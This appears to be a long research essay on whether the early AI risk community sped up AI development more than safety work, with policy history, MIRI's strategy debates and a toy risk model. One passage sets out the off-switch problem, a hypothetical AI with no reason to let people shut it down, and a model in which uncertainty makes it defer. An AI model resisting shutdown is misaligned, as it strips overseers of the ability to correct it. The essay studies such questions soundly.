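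Britain set up its AI Safety Institute when it did almost entirely because of ChatGPT, since no prime minister had proposed anything similar in the two decades before ChatGPT's release. The people and ideas came largely from the early AI risk community and its students. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had helped run GovAI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute. Geoffrey Irving became its chief scientist. The American government set up a similar institute, which hired Paul Christiano in 2024 to lead its safety work.

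Both governments later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the LessWrong count for 2025, the British institute had 75 people, the American one 10 and the European Union's AI Office 50, together about an eighth of the field.

The headcounts suggest a similar division of credit. The first count, of 400 people, dates from a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have drawn any of them into the field. Over the next three years the number of technical researchers doubled, while the number of people working on policy and advocacy grew fivefold. The early community seems to have produced most of the researchers, while ChatGPT seems to have created most of the demand for policy staff.

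### The American proposals of 2026

By 2026, events were alarming Americans more than arguments were. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September went viral, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

The change showed in that autumn's congressional campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it reported no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. Funds that favour regulation kept raising money, some of it from employees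 of OpenAI and Anthropic. One such fund, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to support Scott Wiener, the Californian who wrote SB 1047. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's main mistake was to ignore how voters would react to incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, described in the newsletter Transformer, for which Hashim and Irwin write. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

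- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

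None of them is law, and the United States still has no binding federal rules for advanced models, ten years after Karnofsky worried about premature regulation.

### Landau-Taylor's forecast

Landau-Taylor predicted in January 2025 that persuading governments would backfire in the same way as persuading entrepreneurs. He argued that if the US government came to believe AI was decisive and too dangerous to leave to companies, it would drive the research itself for military purposes, as it had with every powerful technology for a century. He expected the same researchers to move to military laboratories "while mouthing platitudes about 'safety'".

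Nearly two years later, part of this looks right. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "AI-First" strategy for adopting the most advanced models quickly. Its Maven system now lets 20 people do targeting work that used to need 2,000, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* (2026). On 29 September, after a summit with technology executives, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The executives signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

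But the government has not taken over the research. The Force has four members, led by Jay Clayton, a former head of the American securities regulator, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal agencies. Hashim and Irwin report that at its first meeting it ordered a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models, and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, to set up incident reporting. The nearest thing to a state laboratory is the Genesis Mission, begun in November 2025, in which the Energy Department builds AI for science with private partners. Companies still build the leading models with private money. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it went to OpenAI for models instead of trying to make its own.

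The forecast also assumes that alarm is the cause, which doesn't fit the record since 2023 well. President Biden's administration listened most to people who feared catastrophe, and set up an institute to test models. President Trump's administration has pushed hardest for military use, yet it began by mocking those fears. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

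Landau-Taylor could reply that Trump's officials accepted the claim that superintelligence is decisive and ignored the warning attached to it, much as some entrepreneurs had. The new official name is close to the title of Bostrom's book, but by 2026 Meta and OpenAI had been advertising their pursuit of superintelligence for more than a year, and officials could have learned the word from them. Landau-Taylor's forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true, particularly if a war or a serious accident persuades Washington that companies can't be trusted with the technology.

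### How much later the field would have started

If the early community had never existed, some people would still have worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In their 1995 textbook, Russell and his co-author asked what would happen if AI succeeded. Other academics studied why neural networks fail on unusual inputs, and any company selling a chatbot would have hired people to make its answers acceptable. Hinton and Bengio would probably have become alarmed when they saw what the models could do. If the community brought AI forward by about a year, as estimated, this would have happened in late 2023 instead of late 2022.

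How long such a group would have taken to grow to the 600 technical researchers of 2025 depends on its starting size and growth rate. The table covers three combinations.

| Researchers when good chatbots arrive | Time for the number to double | Reaches 600 in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 months | Mid-2026 | About 1 year |
| 60 | 18 months | Late 2028 | About 3 years |
| 30 | 24 months | Mid-2032 | About 7 years |

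In the last row, the new field is the size the real one was in 2015. The real technical field took three years to double after ChatGPT, which suggests that the first row is optimistic. But the policy side doubled about every 16 months, close to the rate in the middle row, so a small field with sudden fame and money can grow quickly.

The true delay would be longer than doubling times suggest, because new recruits need experienced people to teach them, and in 2023 the field's leaders had up to a decade of practice. On the other hand, some of the early research turned out to be of little use for language models, and MIRI, which had done the most of it, closed its technical programme in 2024. A late starter would therefore not have needed all of the early research. Government concern would have been delayed by perhaps a year or two, less than research, because chatbots prompted it. The summit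 might have happened in late 2024, with fewer people who knew what to test for.

A reasonable estimate is that a comparable field would have appeared about three years later without the early work, with a likely range of two to five years. This estimate is as uncertain as the estimate of acceleration, and it rests on similar guesses about what outsiders would have done. The delay is in calendar years and already includes the extra year before good chatbots would have arrived, so comparing it with the acceleration without allowing for that year would count the year twice.

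## Courting technologists and billionaires instead of academia and the public

The early AI risk community might have gained those years of safety research without speeding up AI as much if it had warned professors or voters instead. Technologists and investors are unusually likely and able to respond to a danger by starting a company. But a different audience would have helped little if the message itself caused the speedup, because anyone who hears that AGI is possible and decisive may want to build it.

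### Why a small audience seemed right

For years MIRI did not expect to persuade the AI field. It hoped that a small team, perhaps its own, would build safe AI before anyone built unsafe AI. Yudkowsky explained this in October 2013 at a meeting Karnofsky arranged with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and two critics: Jacob Steinhardt, who studied machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who had not yet worked in AI. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky had "never held out much hope" of approaching some AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe. He said the builders did not have to work at MIRI, but they had to care about safety from the first design decision, and far more than he saw in any existing project.

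A plan like this needs a few brilliant mathematicians and a few donors. It doesn't need voters, or thousands of professors.

Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too big for his team and had to become a field like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he would be much keener on this if he could see how everyone might learn to build a friendly AI without somebody learning to build AGI five years earlier. He thought only about 10 percent of the work concerned an AI's goals, and the other 90 percent was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. Anyone who read that larger part in a journal could use it and skip the work on goals.

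Most academics weren't interested anyway. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". The arguments also took a long time to absorb. In 2013 people around MIRI thought a leading scientist might need 400 hours to catch up, and they didn't know how to get that much time from Andrew Ng. Jaan Tallinn had already spent a surprising amount of time on the arguments.

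Donors like Tallinn could also act quickly. Musk put up $10 million within days of the Puerto Rico conference, three times what the whole field spent in 2015. Transformer reports that American government funders still have little interest in alignment research.

Yudkowsky expected even less of politicians. At the 2013 meeting he ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for outsiders to grasp: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments' understanding stopped somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. As an example of a warning that worked, he cited Leo Szilard, who won over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then Albert Einstein, whose letter persuaded President Roosevelt to take the chain reaction seriously. Yudkowsky doubted that a modern president would listen.

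The example is awkward because Roosevelt's government responded by building the bomb. Amodei disagreed with Yudkowsky about presidents and mentioned the geneticist George Church, whose proposal had won $100 million from the Obama administration, also to build something. Karnofsky said it was "not that hard" to get powerful people's support once a technology had military implications. Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked what those people would do with the technology.

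### A team that could stop

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with MIRI, gave another reason for keeping the team small. Its members could agree to abandon a design if they could not show that it was safe. A whole field can't do this, because somebody always carries on.

Wei Dai, an early LessWrong contributor who later declined to invest in Anthropic, doubted that the team would know when to stop. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he pointed out that philosophers have settled almost none of their important problems to one another's satisfaction, but a friendly AI would have to embody answers to many of them, perhaps permanently. Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page once someone cleared up the confusion, and said that philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures". Dai wrote that he was afraid of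 the team getting the answers wrong and believing they were right, rather than of it failing and wasting its donors' money. Its ability to stop would be no use if it didn't recognize its mistake.

Dai returned to the subject in 2026, in a comment on the first of Ngo's posts, where Ngo had praised the early community for its intellectual clarity. Dai replied that this clarity had included a plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team and potentially just one philosopher, and that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan. Ngo asked how he knew MIRI still had the plan by then. Dai cited its statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former MIRI researcher who told him some time after 2016 that it was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had largely moved on to a more limited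 AI that would carry out one decisive task. Several readers doubted Dai's account, but Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, MIRI did try to justify building AGI itself.

Ngo's main defence was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". The first step was to work out a theory of how intelligent agents reason, before spending much money or computing power on systems nobody understood. MIRI never finished that step, so it never built anything dangerous. OpenAI began by building such systems, and they will still exist if its safety research fails.

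This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't cover what MIRI did to find money and supporters, which had effects whether or not the theory worked. For example, Thiel met DeepMind's founders through MIRI's conference.

The plan also gave MIRI little reason to look for allies. Some of its critics argued in 2013 that if a small group could solve the problem in a few decades, a large part of the AI field could solve it much faster once alarmed. In that case, MIRI would have done better to prepare the field for that moment.

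### Academics and the public heard the warnings too

The community did approach academics, often with billionaires' money. Most of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants went to university teams. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI strategy that Bostrom was to run with colleagues in Cambridge. MIRI received $250,000.

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky asked for a design for an AI that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Steinhardt agreed that the problem mattered but thought several others had to come first. Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre opened in 2016, and that year Russell and three colleagues there, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, published a partial answer called "The Off-Switch Game".

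In their model, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot doesn't. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that U is +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, the person allows the action only when U is positive, so the robot does best by letting the person decide, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

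The result depends on the robot being unsure, since a robot that was certain U was +10 would gain nothing by asking. The benefit of asking also shrinks if the person makes mistakes, and the model doesn't cover an AI that rewrites itself, which was part of the problem Yudkowsky described. Still, the model and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote the same year, suggest that he was too pessimistic about handing such questions to academics.

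Ngo thinks this courtship of academia went too far. *What just happened?* describes "Concrete Problems" as an early step towards the pragmatic research that later made AI more capable. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his series, quotes his charge that the community gave up clear thinking about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology", the way machine learning researchers already saw the subject. By his count, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. He blames this on Karnofsky's respect for prestige. Karnofsky later wrote that the most important thing he had known about MIRI was its lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise.

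The public heard the warnings as well. Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article about superintelligent machines in 2014, the year Bostrom's book became a bestseller. Early in 2015, Tim Urban explained the argument to the many readers of his blog, Wait But Why. But the community organised no protests, did hardly any lobbying, and asked voters for nothing in particular.

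### Starting with academics

Earlier academic work was probably the most promising alternative, but the community could not have paid for much of it. Russell's centre cost Open Philanthropy about $1.1 million a year, more than MIRI spent in four of the five years from 2010 to 2014. The community could have afforded a few papers in good journals, which might have made the subject respectable sooner and given critics something definite to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They run a company that critics accuse of endangering the world, so they have reason to find the case against them vague, but their complaint would be weaker if the subject had more textbooks and peer review.

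Yudkowsky expected little from academic outreach because of the Foresight Institute, which had tried to interest academics in the promise and dangers of nanotechnology. "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work," he said in 2013. Amodei had looked at some of the institute's ideas and found them unconvincing. If other scientists felt the same, the institute's failure is weak evidence of how they would have treated a stronger argument. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute received many applications for its first grants, which shows that academics would at least apply for money to work on AI safety.

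Papers alone would probably not have changed the minds of the field's leaders, since Hinton and Bengio had known the arguments for years before working models alarmed them.

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work because of a warning. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Most complied. The next February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The American government based its own 1976 rules on them.

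AI in 2010 was very different from Berg's field. Berg did the kind of experiment he was warning about, only a few laboratories could do it, and most of them depended on public money. It was also easy to describe the danger that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape. The people warning about AGI in 2010 were mostly outsiders, and most researchers did not expect to see such a machine. When the Future of Life Institute held its own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017, Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever endorsed principles that included cooperating to avoid a race on safety standards, but their companies raced anyway.

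Even the original Asilomar meeting included people who were building the technology. Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, attended and co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the following year.

### Campaigning among the public

A warning to millions of people would also have reached people who could build AGI. Suppose one in a hundred people who hear the warning wants to build it as a result. A conference with 200 guests then produces two would-be builders, and if half the guests are rich or well connected, one of the two can start a company. A bestseller with 100,000 readers produces 1,000 would-be builders, and if only one in a thousand of them has the means, one can start a company too. But the book also reaches many thousands of people who might vote for regulation.

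Technologists got their ideas about AGI from publicly available books more than the community's critics usually acknowledge. Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence*, and Legg came to believe in AGI through a popular book by Kurzweil. Private introductions mattered most for DeepMind's first funding, but OpenAI's founders could have encountered these ideas without personal connections to the community.

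The case for a campaign therefore depends on whether the extra listeners would have acted. Monmouth University found that 44 percent of Americans in 2015 were worried that AI might one day threaten the human race's existence, and 55 percent in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center found a sharper rise in general unease, with the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI growing from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and staying about the same in 2025. Since nearly half of Americans already thought in 2015 that AI might be dangerous, a campaign then would have had to make people care enough to act on that worry, about a technology they had hardly used.

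Yudkowsky and Nate Soares appealed to the public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It became a New York Times bestseller. Reviews ranged from broadly favourable in the Guardian to scathing in the New York Times, and some people who also feared superintelligence thought the book overstated its case. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No government has adopted the ban.

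This reception shows that a large public would listen in 2025, after three years of chatbots, but not that one would have listened in 2012, when MIRI was giving up its conference. In autumn 2026, a resignation at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face seem to have influenced American voters more than any book did.

The fear that the public would garble the message now looks exaggerated, and the history of genetics gives another reason to doubt it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about plans for a laboratory at Harvard, stopped some gene experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel, which included a nurse and a businessman, recommended letting the work go ahead under stricter rules than the federal government's. Governments also proved Yudkowsky's ranking wrong when ministers discussed catastrophic AI risk at Bletchley Park, though only after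 people had seen the technology for themselves.

A campaign would have reduced the community's influence with researchers. During the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described a future in which the AI safety community knew the most about the latest models and had the spirit of early hacker culture. The best young researchers would keep coming because it was the best place to talk about the technology. Few would come if the community spent most of its time trying to stop their work. But this vision also explains how the community came to supply so many of the companies' researchers, which Ngo now complains about.

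### Research without publicity

The early community could also have avoided publicity altogether, with a few researchers working quietly on theory until AGI was close and then offering their results. This would have prevented most of the harm that critics describe, because there would have been no *Superintelligence* for Musk to recommend and no conference where Thiel could meet Hassabis.

In 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new research private, and at the end of 2020 it said that this research had largely failed. The secrecy was probably not the reason, since the problems were very hard, but it did stop outsiders from helping or noticing mistakes.

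Researchers who avoid publicity still need funding. Without its conference, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and his other online writing, the institute would have depended on two or three rich people who already agreed with it.

Silence about the danger would also have left ambitious readers hearing only from people who looked forward to AGI. Kurzweil was already telling a large audience that machines would overtake people within decades and that this would be wonderful.

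Secrecy is also hard to maintain once other people have the same idea. When Szilard asked physicists to hold back their results on the chain reaction in 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

### The price of a small circle

The AI safety community still talks mostly to itself, though its reasons for doing so no longer apply. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes an AI safety field with its own training courses, funders and places to publish. MATS, one of those courses, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Coefficient Giving alone has paid out more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

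Researchers often post their findings on LessWrong or a preprint server because journals and conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that three months in frontier AI is like three years anywhere else. Publishing quickly is useful, but mainstream researchers complain that newcomers to the field read little outside it and so reinvent existing methods. Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers had given him for not submitting papers to the usual machine learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

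The field's experts are also one another's friends, partners and funders. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. Christiano, now at the American government's AI institute, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts honestly. But a politician could easily use these ties to dismiss a METR report, and most Americans trust scientists partly because strangers check their work.

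Ngo's complaint that the community conformed too much is compatible with this picture, because the community was socially closed but deferred to people with prestige or money. Mainstream researchers have closed circles too. People who study AI ethics, for example, work mostly with one another.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) described what it is like to depend on such a circle. He argued that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford thought AGI was about 30 years away and catastrophe unlikely, and that these mistaken beliefs determined how money was given out. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him to expect decisions about MIRI's grants to rest on roughly those views. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which a passenger in an expensive suit stands up and announces a 10 percent chance of serious flooding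 by next week.

Yudkowsky's evidence was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put transformative AI in the 2050s, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. One reader, Matthew Barnett, defended Cotra, pointing out that her forecast was for AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, which Barnett still expects only in about 2045. Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, had seen the reports as honest attempts to reason in public, though he granted that Cotra's and Carlsmith's jobs at a big funder complicated matters. Yudkowsky answered that the two had been earnest but had nonetheless believed what suited their funders and friends.

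The philosopher Toby Ord disputed the part about Oxford. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their forecasts for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the group was 2034, much earlier than Cotra's later estimate, and Ord thinks the dates have held up well. He shared them in a comment under Yudkowsky's post eight years after the exercise. Yudkowsky had apparently not heard of them, though he had known Oxford's researchers since Overcoming Bias.

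## Weighing faster AI against more safety work

The early AI risk community probably brought advanced AI forward by about a year and the safety field forward by about three. The safety field's larger gain doesn't show that the world is safer, because the companies that sped up AI also compete with one another, and competition can make them careless. A small model can weigh the safety field's head start against the lost time and the competition. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of its inputs.

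### A model with three numbers

Let D be the number of years by which the early work started the safety field sooner, and Δ (delta) the number of years by which it brought dangerous AI sooner. Suppose that safety effort, meaning the people, money and knowledge devoted to the problem, doubles every two years. If dangerous AI arrives in year T, then without the early work it would have arrived in year T + Δ, and on any given date the field would have been D years behind. If E is the effort in year zero, the effort available when dangerous AI arrives is:

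- with the early work: E × 2^(T/2)
- without it: E × 2^((T + Δ − D)/2)

Dividing the first line by the second gives 2^((D − Δ)/2), which is greater than one only if D > Δ. Similarly, if a student starts revising three weeks earlier and the school holds the exam one week earlier, the student gains two weeks of revision.

Two more assumptions turn effort into risk. Without the early work, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent. Each doubling of safety effort cuts the risk by a tenth, so one doubling takes it to 18 percent and a second to 16.2 percent. The last ingredient is the race penalty, the factor by which extra competition multiplies the risk. A penalty of 1 means that the early work added no competition beyond what would have existed anyway. Altogether:

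risk = 20% × 0.9^((D − Δ)/2) × race penalty

Suppose the early work started the field five years sooner and brought dangerous AI two years sooner. Safety effort is then three years, or one and a half doublings, further along when dangerous AI arrives, and the risk falls to about 17.1 percent. If the race multiplies that risk by 1.25, it rises to 21.3 percent, which is higher than it would have been without the early work. If the early work instead started the field two years sooner and brought dangerous AI five years sooner, the risk is 23.4 percent even without the race multiplier.

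| D (years) | Δ (years) | Risk, no race penalty | Risk, race penalty of 1.25 | Penalty that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 17.1% | 21.3% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 5 | 23.4% | 29.3% | None: already worse |
| 3 | 1 | 18.0% | 22.5% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15.8% | 19.7% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 |

The third row uses the middle estimates for the early community, and the last two rows use the best and worst combinations within the likely ranges. D is never smaller than Δ in those ranges. If the ranges are roughly right, whether the early work helped depends on the race penalty. With the middle estimates, a race that raised the risk by only 11 percent would cancel the benefit.

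### Where the assumed numbers come from

The 20 percent matters least, because it multiplies everything and can't change which world is safer. It is on the high side of older estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites one survey in which the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, another in which experts on average gave an 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, and Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 percent for this century. (The multiplication does break down when the risk is very high, since 85 percent times 1.25 is more than 100.)

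Doubling every two years fits the period when the field was young. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that effective altruism's funding grew roughly 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, or doubled every 2.2 years. But the number of technical safety researchers took three years to double after ChatGPT. At that slower rate, the middle estimates give a risk of 18.6 percent, and a race penalty of only 1.07 cancels the benefit. A field can also stop growing once it has reached everyone likely to join. If it would have reached that limit before dangerous AI arrived in both worlds, the head start no longer helps by then, but the race penalty remains.

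*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that each doubling of labour helps by a similar amount when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Making AI safe might take anywhere from a thousand to a million years of researchers' labour. If the amount needed is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, going from one thousand years to ten thousand raises the chance of success by about as much as going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

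This supports the shape of the curve, but the figure of a tenth per doubling is a guess. If each doubling cut the risk by a quarter, the middle estimates would give a risk of 15 percent, and it would take a race penalty of 1.33 to cancel the gain. If each doubling cut it by a fiftieth, the risk would be 19.6 percent, and almost any extra competition would outweigh the benefit of the early work.

### What the community thought about timing

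Ord (2014) addressed a version of this problem while the community still had time to use the answer. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he asked whether an hour of work is worth more early or late. Work on a distant danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later find that it was the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. But early work can also change a movement's direction, train people and bring in others, and these changes have longer to produce benefits if they happen sooner.

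Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that an hour spent on growth might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended building up people, money and influence over the next decade and doing most of the research afterwards.

Thirty people working for five years do 150 person-years of work. In 2025 the field had about 1,100 people, so it did more than seven times as much in a single year. If the early community had contributed only its own research, losing even one year of work at today's size would have outweighed that research many times over. D is valuable only if the early researchers, donors and writers are the reason the field became so large.

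One of Ord's readers objected at the time that research and recruitment can't be separated neatly, because a movement that only talks about doing research attracts people who like talking about research. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that some early research was necessary to give the subject academic credibility and keep a movement together.

Cotton-Barratt gave more weight to early research. He pointed out that only people already in the field could work on the dangers of AI that arrived soon, while many more would be able to work on those of AI that arrived in 50 years. He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates comparing AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. The median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work aimed at it was 1.5 times as well targeted, and that the later problem would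 receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a little extra research on early arrival was worth about three times as much as the same amount on late arrival.

A second version assumed, like the model above, that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. This reversed the answer, making work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions. His colleagues' estimate of the dates has held up poorly. Two years later, six of the eight forecasts that Ord collected at the same institute put AGI within the 20-year window.

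Ord and Cotton-Barratt both treated AI's arrival date as something the movement had to guess and could not affect. Ord warned that a movement growing too fast might lose its values or collapse, and Cotton-Barratt warned that it might look silly if AI came late. Neither mentioned that some of the new people might build AI. In the model's terms, they worked out how to make D large while assuming that Δ was zero and the race penalty was 1. This simplification was reasonable for most other dangers, since tracking asteroids does not bring any of them closer. But critics had already raised the "arms race" objection with leaders of the AI campaign in 2013.

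### When concern follows capability

The model treats D and Δ as separate, but they may be linked. If people start to worry about AI only when they see what it can do, then speeding up AI also makes them worry sooner.

Suppose the early warnings alone gave the field a two-year head start, and everyone who joined later did so because of what AI could do. Then D is 2 + Δ, and the field's advantage is two years however much the community sped up AI. If only half of the field's growth responds to AI's progress, D is 2 + Δ/2, and the advantage falls to zero when Δ reaches four years.

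Both cases are probably partly right, since ChatGPT seems to have created most of the demand for policy staff while the early community produced most of the researchers. Concern inside the companies has also grown as their models have advanced. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, including senior executives, had asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary.

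This link weakens the critics' strongest claim, because if the community made ChatGPT appear many years early, it also made the public start worrying about AI many years early.

But worry takes time to become useful. A scientist who becomes alarmed this year may need two or three years to learn the subject, and a government may need longer to pass a law. Bringing AI forward by a year also brings the alarm forward by a year, but the response still takes as long. If AI progress speeds up in the meantime, the response arrives too late.

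### Research that takes time and research that needs strong models

Counting effort in people also leaves out serial research time, which hiring can't replace. Ord gave this as another reason to start some work early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race to AGI in which the chance that AGI is safe depends only on how long researchers have worked on safety before release, with each extra month helping less than the last. In the model, a developer that releases AGI with no such period almost guarantees a disaster.

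The need for calendar time doesn't clearly favour critics of the early community, though they often cite it. If research has to proceed in stages, it needs enough years between its start and the arrival of dangerous AI. The early work made the research start D years earlier and dangerous AI arrive Δ years earlier, so the time available still changes by D − Δ. The critics' argument works if D is smaller for this kind of research than for the field as a whole. It may be smaller, because a few theorists can begin without a movement behind them, but it may also be larger, because MIRI did most of the early theory and few other institutions would have paid for it. Ord was less certain of the effect of calendar time than of any other effect he listed, and the business examples he knew of suggested that work needs a head start of a couple of years at most.

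Other research can't start until the models are nearly finished. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can first examine a system capable of AGI, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. In his scenarios the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first few months, then 25 percent for about a year, and much more slowly after that.

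Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when such late research beats early research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper treats safety knowledge as a stock that makes every later model safer. A month's pause adds to the stock but also exposes people to the current model for another month. The pause is worth taking if the extra knowledge reduces future risk by more than the month of exposure adds.

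In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if nobody slows down. A 12-month pause at the start, which frees computing power for safety research, cuts that chance to 15 percent, and a later pause reduces it less. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make research three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless. The best time to pause is then the tenth month, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

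The scenario covers only the last months before superhuman AI, so it can't be applied directly to 2005 or 2015. But much of the early community's research did lose its value once language models arrived, while the people the community trained were able to switch to other topics. This fits Ord's advice to build general resources first and suggests that D should mostly measure experienced people, not published results.

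If research on near-final models matters most, bringing AI forward by a year before 2022 did less damage than shortening the final stage by a year would. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time late in AI's development is worth much more than time early on, partly because AI will by then be capable enough to help with alignment. If so, the damage from haste would be mainly the race penalty.

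### How large the race penalty could be

A company that develops AI faster improves its own chance of winning the market, but everyone shares the added danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates the effect in the same 18-month scenario. When three companies compete, each puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen to serve all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

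In Gan's model, extra safety work affects the risk much less than speed does. If every company raised the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5 percent to 25 percent and kept racing, the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. That fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling cuts the risk by about 13 percent, close to the tenth assumed above. By this model, a community that doubled the safety field and also intensified the race could easily have left the world worse off.

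This result depends partly on the model's assumptions. In Gan's model, half of the progress on safety happens even if the companies devote no computing power to it, so AI becomes safer just with time. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race as fast as assumed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition reproduces that speed.

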